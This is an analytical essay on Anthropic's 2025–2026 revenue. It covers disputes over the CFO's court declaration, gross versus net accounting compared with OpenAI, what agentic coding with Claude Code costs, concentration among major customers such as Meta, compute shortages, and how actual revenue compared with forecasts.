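The most serious challenge to Anthropic's figures came from a court declaration by its own chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. He submitted it in support of the lawsuit Anthropic filed against the US government on March 9, 2026, over Hegseth's decision to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Clearinghouse's database of lawsuits lists the case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of the declaration, including the statement that Anthropic had generated revenue "exceeding $5 billion to date."

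Critics said this was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public statements. *Where's Ed* (2026), a post on the blog flyingpenguin, makes the case using figures collected by Ed Zitron, a writer known for attacking the AI industry's finances. It divides each of Anthropic's annualized figures by 12 to get that month's revenue, so $3 billion in May 2025 implies $250 million for the month. Zitron added up the months from January 2025 to early March 2026, filling gaps with the lower figures, and got about $6.66 billion. Rao had told the court that Anthropic's revenue exceeded $5 billion, which the post takes to mean only slightly more. It concludes that the annualized figures overstated revenue by 25 to 35 percent.

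The blog also gives a shorter version of the argument. Anthropic's figures for December through early March imply about $4.25 billion of revenue. If the company had only ever earned about $5 billion, it would have earned less than $750 million before December 2025. That is impossible, because it had been announcing annualized revenue of several billion dollars since the summer.

In May, Zitron (2026) made a similar calculation in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, using the Wall Street Journal's newer report that Anthropic earned $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Compared with lifetime revenue of about $5 billion, that would mean Anthropic had earned more than 90 percent of all its revenue in a single quarter. This calculation has another problem, because the quarter ended three weeks after Rao's declaration and the $4.8 billion therefore includes revenue from after that date.

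All these calculations assume that Rao's $5 billion figure included revenue up to March 9, but it covered revenue only through the end of 2025. In March, outsiders had to rely on an anonymous source for that end date, cited in the Breakingviews column that latinodev quotes. They can now check it against the accounts that Anthropic published when it went public.

Anthropic's reported revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion, so its revenue before 2025 must have been at least $415 million for Rao's statement to be true. The company entered 2025 with annualized revenue of about $1 billion, or $83 million a month, and says it had been growing about tenfold a year. If monthly revenue grew steadily at that rate to reach $83 million in December 2024, Anthropic earned about $430 million in 2024 and $43 million in 2023. With the 2025 figure, that makes a total of about $5.06 billion.

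That estimate assumes smooth growth, but the total can't have been very different. The investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, finds in the filing that quarterly revenue was only $197 million around the beginning of 2025. Revenue rose throughout 2024, so that year's total can't have exceeded about $800 million. Lifetime revenue at the end of 2025 was therefore between $4.6 billion and $5.5 billion, which is consistent with "exceeding $5 billion".

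It also fits annualized revenue of $19 billion two months later. To reach that rate, Anthropic needed to bill only about $1.5 billion in the latest month, none of which was in Rao's total. The blog aptly compares annualized revenue to a car's speedometer and lifetime revenue to its odometer, but revenue grew rapidly between December 31, the date of the lifetime figure, and about March 1, the date of the annualized one.

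The accounts also contradict the claim that the annualized figures were 25 to 35 percent too high. If you take the 2025 figures in the blog's table and assume that revenue rose in a straight line from each one to the next, they imply about $4.4 billion of revenue for the year. Anthropic recorded slightly more than that. (A fuller comparison has to include the 2026 quarters, when growth was faster and the figures were much larger.)

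The critics were right that Rao's sentence was confusing. Rao wrote "to date" without specifying the date, and readers would naturally assume it was the date of the declaration. By March 9, Anthropic had probably earned another $2.5 billion to $3 billion, so the total was closer to $8 billion. The sentence was still accurate, because Rao claimed only that the total exceeded $5 billion.

A big revenue figure would not have helped Rao's case much, though the blog argues that he would have used the biggest number available to impress the court. Rao was arguing that the government's actions could frighten away the investors Anthropic depends on. The company had spent more than $10 billion on training and running its models, and had raised more than $60 billion because revenue could not pay for everything it needed.

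### Gross and net reporting

Another complaint is about how Anthropic counts sales made through other companies. Businesses can buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many of them already have accounts and which take a cut of the sale. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and treats the cut as an expense, which is called gross reporting. OpenAI uses net reporting for certain sales through partners, counting only the share it receives.

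Both methods comply with GAAP, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills consulted, says the choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. If Anthropic is the seller and Amazon is a sales channel, Anthropic can count the whole price as revenue.

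Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of each dollar it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis cited in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. The table uses the example of a customer buying $100 of Claude through such a platform and assumes that running the model costs $50.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
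| Platform's cut, as an expense | $16 | – |
| Cost of running the model | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $34 | $34 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 34% | 40% |

The company has the same amount of money whether it reports revenue gross or net, but gross reporting makes it look bigger and net reporting makes it look more profitable for its size.

The effect on Anthropic's total revenue is fairly small. Cloud partners accounted for half of its 2025 revenue, according to the same Reuters analysis. A headline listed beneath 董's article gives 47 percent for Amazon and Google. If the partners keep 16 percent of half the revenue, net reporting would lower the total by about 8 percent, from $19 billion to roughly $17.5 billion.

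OpenAI put the difference much higher. In April 2026 its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic's run rate was "inflated" and that its accounting made revenue "look bigger than it is," as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Dresser objected in particular to Anthropic's "grossing up" of its revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue of $30 billion was about $8 billion too high. Gizmodo observes that subtracting that amount conveniently put Anthropic at $22 billion, behind OpenAI's reported revenue of roughly $24 billion.

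Dresser was right that the two companies' figures were not comparable, but $8 billion looks like far too large a correction. If half of the $30 billion came through cloud platforms and the platforms kept 16 percent of that half, their cut was $2.4 billion. Even if every sale had gone through a platform, the cut would have been only $4.8 billion. OpenAI may have been subtracting other payments, such as what Anthropic pays cloud companies to run its models. Subtracting only the $2.4 billion leaves Anthropic at $27.6 billion, still ahead of OpenAI.

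### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

Six months later, OpenAI's revenue caused confusion for the same reason. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, and other news organizations published the same figure. On October 8, it emerged that OpenAI had given investors a figure of almost $50 billion for September. According to Mills' sources, the $70 billion figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

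Technology shares fell that Thursday, partly because of the lower figure, 董 writes. Investors had learned something about OpenAI's accounting, but its customers' spending had not changed. The episode offered little reassurance to people worried about share prices, because investors were relying heavily on OpenAI's revenue figure to judge AI companies and many of them evidently did not know what it measured.

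The $20 billion correction is also oddly large. If OpenAI's partners kept 16 percent of each sale, as Anthropic's do, they would need to sell $125 billion of OpenAI's services a year to account for it, well above even the grossed-up total of $70 billion. The partners must therefore keep a much larger share, or OpenAI must leave some of these sales out of its revenue altogether. KSL says OpenAI leaves out sales through platforms such as Amazon's and Google's, whereas Mills says OpenAI records its share of certain partner sales.

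Outsiders therefore can't convert one company's figures into the other's by adding or subtracting a fixed percentage. Investors who tried concluded that they didn't have enough information, according to the Bloomberg report. If both companies' annualized revenue is counted gross, they may have been fairly close in September. OpenAI was near $70 billion, and Anthropic was between the $65 billion it reached in July and the $81 billion it announced for the end of October. If revenue is counted net, Anthropic had a clearer lead, since even its July figure would be about $60 billion, compared with OpenAI's $50 billion.

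### What this changes in the bubble argument

Lee's argument about Anthropic still holds under net reporting. If cloud platforms took about 8 percent of revenue throughout, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $8.3 billion to $17.5 billion instead of from $9 billion to $19 billion, which is still more than double. The result would be different only if the share of sales made through the platforms, or the cut they took, changed a great deal in two months.

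Even with no growth after February, Anthropic would have earned more in 2026 than the $15.2 billion it forecast in the fall. It would have earned about $18 billion by its own method, or $16.6 billion after subtracting the platforms' cut. The forecast was probably gross too, so the comparison probably doesn't require subtracting that cut. The same set of projections put 2025 revenue at $4.7 billion, very close to the $4.585 billion that Anthropic later reported using gross accounting.

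The better method for judging whether the industry has overbuilt depends on whose costs the revenue has to cover. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon, the full $100 is spending on AI, and the $16 that Amazon keeps can help pay for its data centers. Gross revenue is therefore the better measure of customer spending across the whole industry, as long as Amazon's $16 is not counted twice.

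Net revenue is more useful for judging whether a particular company can meet its debts and contracts. OpenAI can't pay Oracle with money that Microsoft or another partner has kept, so someone who has lent money to Oracle should judge OpenAI by the $50 billion in net revenue, even if OpenAI's customers are spending $70 billion.

Industry totals often mix the two methods. You and Bye put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, but they acknowledge in a footnote that this adds Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue. Counting Anthropic's revenue net would lower the total by about $5 billion, while counting OpenAI's gross could raise it by several times that amount, judging by the gap in September. Both adjustments are small compared with the more than $700 billion that JPMorgan's Cembalest expected private companies to spend on AI that year.

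## What customers were buying

Most of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 came from customers using its models to write software. *TokenBudgeting*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), estimates that coding accounted for more than 70 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue. Programmers had for years used AI largely to suggest the next few lines of code. Over the winter they began giving it whole tasks, which use far more tokens.

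### Claude Code and Opus 4.5

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. A developer asks it to fix a bug or add a feature, and it reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if something fails. Anthropic released it to the general public in May 2025. When it announced its purchase of Bun, whose software Claude Code relies on, Anthropic said Claude Code had reached $1 billion of annualized revenue by November. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic put the figure at more than $2.5 billion, over twice what it had been on January 1. Weekly users also doubled in those six weeks, so new users accounted for much of that growth.

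Claude Opus 4.5, which many people credit for the change, came out in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, it scored higher than any human candidate had on a two-hour exam the company gives engineering applicants, though Anthropic let it make several attempts and pick the best. One early customer reported that it performed consistently on its own through half-hour coding sessions. Anthropic also removed the special limits on Opus use in Claude Code.

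The new model was also two-thirds cheaper than earlier Opus models, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written (The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*). Some customers found that it needed half as many tokens for the same work. If both savings apply to a task, its cost falls by five-sixths, and Anthropic has to sell six times as many such tasks to earn the same revenue.

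Few customers saved that much, because the old Opus had been too expensive for everyday work. Many programmers were using Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced model, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Opus 4.5 cost two-thirds more per token. But on a standard programming test, Opus 4.5 at its highest effort setting got better results than Sonnet 4.5 with 48 percent fewer output tokens, so its output cost about 13 percent less. These programmers had good reason to switch, but no obvious reason to spend more unless they gave the model more work.

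Claude Code's own revenue explains only part of Anthropic's surge. In February it made up about 18 percent of the company's $14 billion of annualized revenue, having added at least $1.25 billion since the start of the year, or a quarter of the total increase. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic acquires Bun*, had suspected that Claude Code drove much of Anthropic's growth in 2025, but the $1 billion announced for Claude Code for November was only about a seventh of Anthropic's October total. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* still calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst.

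The two views are compatible if you count programming tools that other companies build on Anthropic's models, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Anthropic receives their users' spending as ordinary usage charges. If coding was already 70 percent of Anthropic's revenue in February, it was bringing in almost $10 billion a year, about four times Claude Code's figure. A better model improves all these tools, so Opus 4.5 probably contributed more to the surge than Claude Code did.

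### Why an agent costs more than a chat

In a chat, the model reads a question and writes an answer, while an agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a command, such as one to open a file. Software on the developer's computer runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to determine its next step. A modest task can take dozens of rounds.

The rounds get longer as the work goes on. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends the full conversation with every request, so on the fiftieth round the model rereads the first forty-nine. To make this affordable, Anthropic stores text the model has already read and charges much less for reading it again.

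The example below uses the fall 2026 prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* for Claude Opus 5.5, the model the company recommends for most everyday coding. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 50 steps to fix a bug. At each step it writes 500 tokens and receives 1,500 tokens of results, so the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a step.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
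|---|---|---|---|
| Text read and stored for the first time | 118,000 | $5.00 | $0.59 |
| Stored text read again | 3,332,000 | $0.20 | $0.67 |
| Text the model writes | 25,000 | $20.00 | $0.50 |
| Total | 3,475,000 | | $1.76 |

A chat with a 500-token question and a 500-token answer would cost 1.2 cents. The bug fix uses about 3,500 times as many tokens and costs almost 150 times as much. Without the discount for stored text, it would cost more than $14. Longer tasks cost disproportionately more because of the rereading. A fix that takes 100 steps instead of 50 costs $4.43, about two and a half times as much.

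The cost of real tasks varies enormously. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on a slightly more expensive model costs about 70 cents. Willison describes a 2026 project at Anthropic in which many agents worked in parallel on Bun. It used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion tokens of stored text and 690 million tokens of output, which would have cost an outside customer about $165,000.

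Typical spending is much lower, but it rose quickly. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave an average of $6 per developer per day, or about $50 to $60 a month with the Sonnet model of the time. By the summer of 2026, business customers averaged about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 per developer per month. The two sets of figures may cover different kinds of customers. If they are comparable, the monthly cost per developer roughly tripled or quadrupled while the daily cost only doubled, so developers also used the tool on more days, perhaps 12 to 19 a month instead of 8 to 10.

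Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, which rise with the number of tokens used and which large businesses pay on top of a fee for each employee. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* warns administrators that Claude Code and Cowork, a similar agent for office work, use tokens at a much higher rate than chat. Because these businesses pay more when they use more, Anthropic could overtake OpenAI in revenue with far fewer users. A subscriber on the $20 monthly plan, by contrast, pays nothing extra for running an agent all afternoon, until they reach the plan's limit and have to wait, pay for extra usage or move to a plan costing $100 or $200.

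### Who paid

Fairly large businesses drove the surge. In February 2026, Anthropic had more than 500 customers spending at a rate of over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. By April it had more than 1,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth*. At the end of September it had more than 1,900, about 250 of which had spent at least $10 million (EconoTimes).

The earlier counts annualized recent spending, so a company could qualify with one expensive month. The September count was stricter and included only customers that had generated $1 million of revenue over the previous 12 months. The list of big customers therefore grew by more than the difference between the counts, and one could no longer object that a burst of experimentation had inflated it.

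In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

Much of the revenue still depends on a few buyers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports from Anthropic's IPO filing that its five largest customers provided about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That comes to about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. None of them accounted for more than 10 percent, according to Sacra. Since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through three cloud platforms, the customers in the filing must be the businesses that buy through the platforms, not the platforms themselves.

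Revenue became less concentrated in the third quarter. Customers outside the top five generated 79 percent of that quarter's revenue, leaving 21 percent for the top five. The top five's share over the first nine months was 25 percent, so their share in the first half must have been about 29 percent. The biggest customers therefore accounted for a larger share of revenue during the surge that Lee wrote about than afterward.

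Spending is uneven among ordinary businesses too. Ramp's figures, which Huang and colleagues cite, put annual AI spending per employee at about $90,000 for companies at the 99th percentile, $7,300 at the 90th and $136 at the median. Huang and colleagues conclude that spending has plenty of room to grow, because most companies have barely started. The figures are equally consistent with AI being worth a great deal to software companies and little to anyone else. Huang and colleagues also say that many companies between the 90th and 99th percentiles are venture-funded start-ups whose products run on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Paul Graham's story about Yahoo is a reason to worry about such customers, since some of their spending is investors' money. However, Huang and colleagues say these start-ups' own revenue is accelerating.

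Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The estimate does not include violators it failed to identify. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) says that Anthropic is not predicting the loss of all that business, and the company did not say how much of it stricter enforcement would remove. Because these customers paid, their spending counts as past demand, but it is a less reliable basis for forecasting future revenue.

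The rest of the revenue isn't secure either. Michael Levine, the chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space," because a competitor might release a better model. Customers may also leave when Anthropic starts competing with them. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released its own legal product.

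### Did Meta cause the spring jump?

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $19 billion in early March to more than $30 billion on April 6. That same day, news broke that a Meta employee had built a dashboard called "Claudeonomics," which ranked colleagues by the number of tokens they used and gave the leaders titles such as "Token Legend." *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Meta employees had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some had left agents running for hours to improve their scores. The dashboard was taken down two days after the story appeared.

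The newsletter writer Alberto (2026) suggested in *Weekly Top Picks #118* that the contest might help explain Anthropic's revenue jump. He assumed that Meta mostly used Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable widely available model, at a 40 percent discount, and estimated its bill at $540 million a month, or about $6.5 billion a year. That would be more than half of the $11 billion increase. But he thought Meta was only one of several causes, and acknowledged that it could probably pay much less for its tokens.

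His estimate implies a price of $15 per million tokens before the discount. This is halfway between Opus 4.6's prices of $5 for reading and $25 for writing, as if Meta's agents wrote half of all the tokens they used. But agents mostly reread stored text, which made up 92 percent of the tokens in the Bun project, while output made up less than 1 percent. The token count alone doesn't show whether the dashboard included stored text. If it did, 60 trillion tokens in the same mix as Bun's would cost about $63 million at Opus 4.6's list prices, before any discount. If it counted only new input and output, the bill would be about $450 million after the discount, close to Alberto's figure.

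Around April, Meta executives discussed a projection of up to $10 billion a year in spending on Anthropic's models, according to New York Times reporting summarized in TNW's *Meta projected spending up to $10bn a year on Anthropic’s AI models*. Meta then cut back, but it was still paying Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars a month in late summer. Huang and colleagues estimated in June that Meta provided 3 to 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $120 million to $200 million a month at the time. No customer exceeded 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, so Meta paid at most about $3.3 billion in that period, an average of $370 million a month, which is well below a rate of $10 billion a year.

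Timing is a bigger problem for the theory, because Meta's spending would have had to rise in March to explain that month's jump. TNW dates the surge in Meta's use of Claude Code to the start of the year, and Huang and colleagues say Meta was already using 70 trillion tokens a month in February, more than the 60 trillion on the dashboard. The two counts may not be comparable, but they don't show a sudden increase in March. Meta's spending more likely contributed to the earlier growth from $9 billion to $19 billion.

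That would weaken Lee's argument but not overturn it. If Meta had paid nothing before January and was paying $370 million a month by the end of February, Anthropic's annualized revenue without Meta would still have risen from $9 billion to about $14.6 billion, or by more than 60 percent, in two months. Anthropic would have needed a little more growth to beat its fall forecast. With Huang and colleagues' lower estimate, it would already have beaten the forecast.

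Meta also shows how quickly a large customer can become a competitor. Its employees increasingly use Muse Code, a programming tool Meta launched in August. Nat Friedman, who runs Meta's AI products, told some of them that avoiding Anthropic's tools could lower Anthropic's revenue before it went public.

### What customers got for the money

Businesses don't usually multiply their spending on something useless, so the surge was some evidence that customers were getting value. That evidence was weaker than usual in spring 2026, because some companies were rewarding employees for using tokens. OpenAI, for example, had a leaderboard for token use. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens, though he has an interest in saying so, since nearly every token sold creates demand for chips. Meta's chief technology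 officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of their salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive.

In a July 2025 trial that skeptics cited that fall, METR found that programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and even afterward they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

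The result was good evidence about the tools of early 2025. The programmers mostly used Cursor with Claude models released well before Opus 4.5, and they knew their projects so well that an AI model had less to add. A trial of 16 people working on familiar code also provides little evidence about beginners or people starting new projects.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and published its first results in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished about 18 percent faster with AI, while new recruits were about 4 percent faster. Neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to join and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so METR thought the true speedup was likely larger. But it considered the data too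 unreliable to say by how much, and began redesigning the experiment.

METR's results show improvement in less than a year, but they don't show that a company spending $200 a month on each programmer gets its money back. If a programmer costs an employer $10,000 a month, the tool pays for itself by saving 2 percent of their time, and a 4 percent speedup would cover the average bill twice over. Bosworth's engineer, whose tokens cost as much as his salary, would have to become at least twice as productive to justify the expense.

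Evidence from outside programming is mostly anecdotal. An Amazon recruiter told Huang and colleagues that AI tools had halved the six to nine months it took to place a senior engineer within the company. An employee of a data company told them that a week's work now took a few hours. Sacra cites a report by the consulting firm PwC that a process for assessing insurance risks had shrunk from ten weeks to ten days. These accounts come from people who chose to talk about their successes or, in PwC's case, from a firm that sells Claude-based services to its clients.

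Companies' budgets are a better test, because finance departments have no reason to care about leaderboards. By June, most of the companies Huang and colleagues spoke to had capped what employees could spend on AI. Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. A pharmaceutical company allowed $500, while Stripe and the software company Workday allowed about $2,000.

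Most of these caps would affect only the heaviest users. Uber's is at least six times the average cost per developer of using Claude Code. An American aerospace manufacturer set a tighter cap of $250 a month, which some of its most active users reached in four days. It also switched off Anthropic's most expensive options. A travel company switched its default model from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet. Huang and colleagues conclude that the excesses at Meta and Uber came from bad incentives and that spending elsewhere was safe. They have a stake in this view, since SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI revenue to investors. They also met many of their interviewees at an AI conference, which presumably attracted few skeptics.

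After companies imposed limits, Anthropic's revenue still rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, even though new prices and contractual discounts reduced it by about $600 million. This supports the view that waste wasn't driving the surge, because if it had been, revenue should have fallen or at least leveled off.

Customers who had already tried Claude were also buying much more of it. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, according to Sacra, which means that customers who were paying a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who left. Total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier. If the retention figure covers the same period and all customers, those customers account for almost three-quarters of the quarter's revenue. They probably think Claude is useful, though many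 were still experimenting, and a start-up may spend more simply because it has raised more money.

### A shortage of compute

Anthropic might have sold more in spring 2026 if it had had more chips. In March it tightened limits on how much subscribers could use Claude during peak hours, which a company with spare capacity would have little reason to do. Rental prices for older Nvidia chips were also rising, though they normally fall as better chips arrive. This suggests the shortage extended well beyond Anthropic.

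The shortage was almost unavoidable because Anthropic has to plan so far ahead. EconoTimes reports, citing the company's filing, that Anthropic arranges its long-term compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. It would have ordered the capacity for April 2026 between October 2024 and April 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $3 billion, but by the time the chips arrived that figure was $30 billion. To fill such gaps, Anthropic rents short-term capacity, which costs more and later reduced its profit margins.

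In June, Anthropic also offered to buy up to $10 billion of computing power from Meta over two years, TNW reports, though neither company has announced a deal. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, plus access to chips owned by SpaceX. Large contracts like these show what Anthropic expected to need in later years, so they are weaker evidence of an immediate shortage than the limits on subscribers.

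The shortage supports Lee's view that demand was real, because revenue understates demand when a company has to ration what it sells. The rising rents also count against Burry's view of aging chips. But the whole industry was responding to the shortage by building more data centers. Companies that signed contracts at its height would not receive much of the capacity until 2027, when they would need customer demand to be as strong as it had been in the spring of 2026.

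## How 2026 revenue compared with the forecasts

In fall 2025, Anthropic forecast $15.2 billion of revenue for 2026. By March, its annualized revenue was $19 billion, enough to beat the forecast without further growth. That figure more than quadrupled by the end of October, and the company will probably finish the year with about $54 billion of revenue. OpenAI had forecast $30 billion and is heading for about $35 billion. Skeptics had doubted both forecasts, which turned out to be too low. However, by November OpenAI was well behind a higher target it had set for the end of the year.

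### Anthropic's growth after March

Anthropic published new annualized revenue figures as it raised money and signed deals. Willison lists two of them, $30 billion on April 6 and $47 billion in May. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cites an unnamed source for the next figure, more than $65 billion by the end of July. In October Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. An amendment on November 10 put annualized revenue at about $81 billion on October 31. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier.

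The first growth rate in the table is measured from the $9 billion at the end of 2025.

| Date in 2026 | Annualized revenue | Average monthly growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $19 billion | 45% |
| April 6 | $30 billion | about 50% |
| May | $47 billion | about 40% |
| End of July | $65 billion | about 13% |
| End of September | $71 billion | about 4.5% |
| End of October | $81 billion | 14% |

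Some of these rates are rough, because Anthropic said in late May only that it had passed $47 billion "earlier this month," and several of the other figures are round numbers it had just passed. Small corrections wouldn't change the pattern that revenue grew by 40 or 50 percent a month until May and much more slowly over the summer.

Anthropic had aimed to end 2026 with annualized revenue of $20 billion, or $26 billion in its best case. It had passed both figures by April 6. A September report gave a figure of more than $100 billion, but Anthropic's annualized revenue was far below that at the time. Even at October's growth rate, it would not reach $100 billion until the second half of December.

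Recorded revenue, the figure to compare with the $15.2 billion forecast, was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or $33.2 billion in nine months. Anthropic therefore passed its full-year forecast in the first half, probably about a week before the end of June, since it was then earning roughly $160 million a day. By mid-July it had probably also passed the $18 billion it had forecast in January.

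Anthropic has not published revenue figures for the months after October. It took in about $6.8 billion in October, bringing the total for the year so far to roughly $40 billion. If revenue stays at October's pace, the full-year total will be about $54 billion. If it grows by 14 percent a month in November and December, the total will be about $57 billion, and if it shrinks by 10 percent a month, about $52 billion. All three estimates are more than three times the fall forecast. Subtracting what cloud platforms keep from their sales of Claude would lower the middle estimate to roughly $49 billion, still far above the forecast.

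In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's most optimistic forecast for its 2027 revenue was $38.9 billion. The company probably earned that much in the first ten months of 2026. In January 2026 it raised the 2027 forecast to $55 billion, about what it now seems likely to earn in 2026.

The same summer projections put 2025 revenue at $4.7 billion, close to the audited $4.585 billion, but half of that year was already over when Anthropic made them. The accounts for late 2025 also gave no sign that growth would accelerate as much as it did. Revenue rose by 48 percent from the third quarter to the fourth, then by 132 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

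Anthropic had full access to its own sales data, yet it underestimated the following year's revenue by a factor of about three and a half. The higher revenue was welcome news for investors, but people should be wary of the company's next forecast because it might also fail to predict a slump.

### Checking the annualized figures against the accounts

Anthropic's 2025 accounts contradicted the critics who thought its annualized revenue figures were 25 to 35 percent too high. The 2026 accounts are a harder test of such figures because revenue was changing quickly.

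As a quick check, third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, as Ehsan points out. This falls between the annualized figures for the end of July and the end of September, which is about where it should be.

A better check uses the whole series of annualized figures. Each figure mostly reflects the previous 28 days, so it gives the company's pace about two weeks before its date (around March 23 for the April 6 figure). If you assume that revenue grew by a steady percentage between these points, you can estimate each day's revenue and add up the days in a quarter. The table compares these totals with the revenue Anthropic recorded. It includes the $14 billion figure from February and assumes that Anthropic passed $47 billion on May 14.

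| Period in 2026 | Estimate from annualized figures | Recorded revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion | 2% |
| Second quarter | $12.3 billion | $11.56 billion | 6% |
| Third quarter | $17.1 billion | $16.96 billion | 1% |
| Nine months | $34.2 billion | $33.24 billion | 3% |

The annualized figures fit the accounts well. The largest gap is in the second quarter, and its size depends heavily on when in May Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion. If that happened on May 27, the day before Anthropic announced the figure, the estimate for the quarter falls to $11.7 billion, 1 percent above the recorded amount.

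Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the quarterly accounts are unaudited, so auditors could still find mistakes. But for the critics' estimate to be right, Anthropic would also have had to overstate its recorded revenue by billions of dollars, and by about the same proportion every quarter.

Press reports of Anthropic's recorded revenue were also fairly accurate. In August, Fortune carried Bloomberg's report of more than $11.5 billion for the second quarter. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, the Financial Times reported $16.8 billion for the third quarter in mid-October. The filing put it at $16.96 billion less than three weeks later. By contrast, leaks about OpenAI's annualized revenue were off by about $20 billion.

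The figure I would trust least in the series is the first one.

Ehsan reports that the filing includes a warning that holidays can affect annualized revenue, and the $9 billion figure for the end of 2025 covers the weeks around Christmas. If customers used Claude 10 percent less than usual in those weeks, the underlying pace was $10 billion a year, and revenue then rose by 90 percent in two months instead of 111 percent. Lee's conclusion would still hold at the lower growth rate. The figure for the end of 2026 will also cover Christmas, so a low figure won't necessarily mean that demand has fallen.

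### A slow summer

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, but only 47 percent from the second to the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

Even the 47 percent increase in third-quarter revenue overstates Anthropic's growth over the summer. By the end of June, its annualized revenue was already about $60 billion, well above its average for April to June. If it had stopped growing then, its third-quarter revenue would still have been about 30 percent higher than its second-quarter revenue, so most of the quarter's growth came from sales it had won by June. In August and September together, its annualized revenue rose by about $6 billion, roughly what it had been gaining every two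 weeks in April and early May.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blames Anthropic's models, which he says compared poorly with rivals' in practical quality for a time. He writes that people disliked three successive versions of Opus, some customers had concerns about data retention with Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons.

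Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Without the $600 million that they and contractual discounts cost Anthropic, third-quarter revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47 percent, still far below 144 percent. (This assumes that customers would have used Claude just as much at the old prices, which is generous.)

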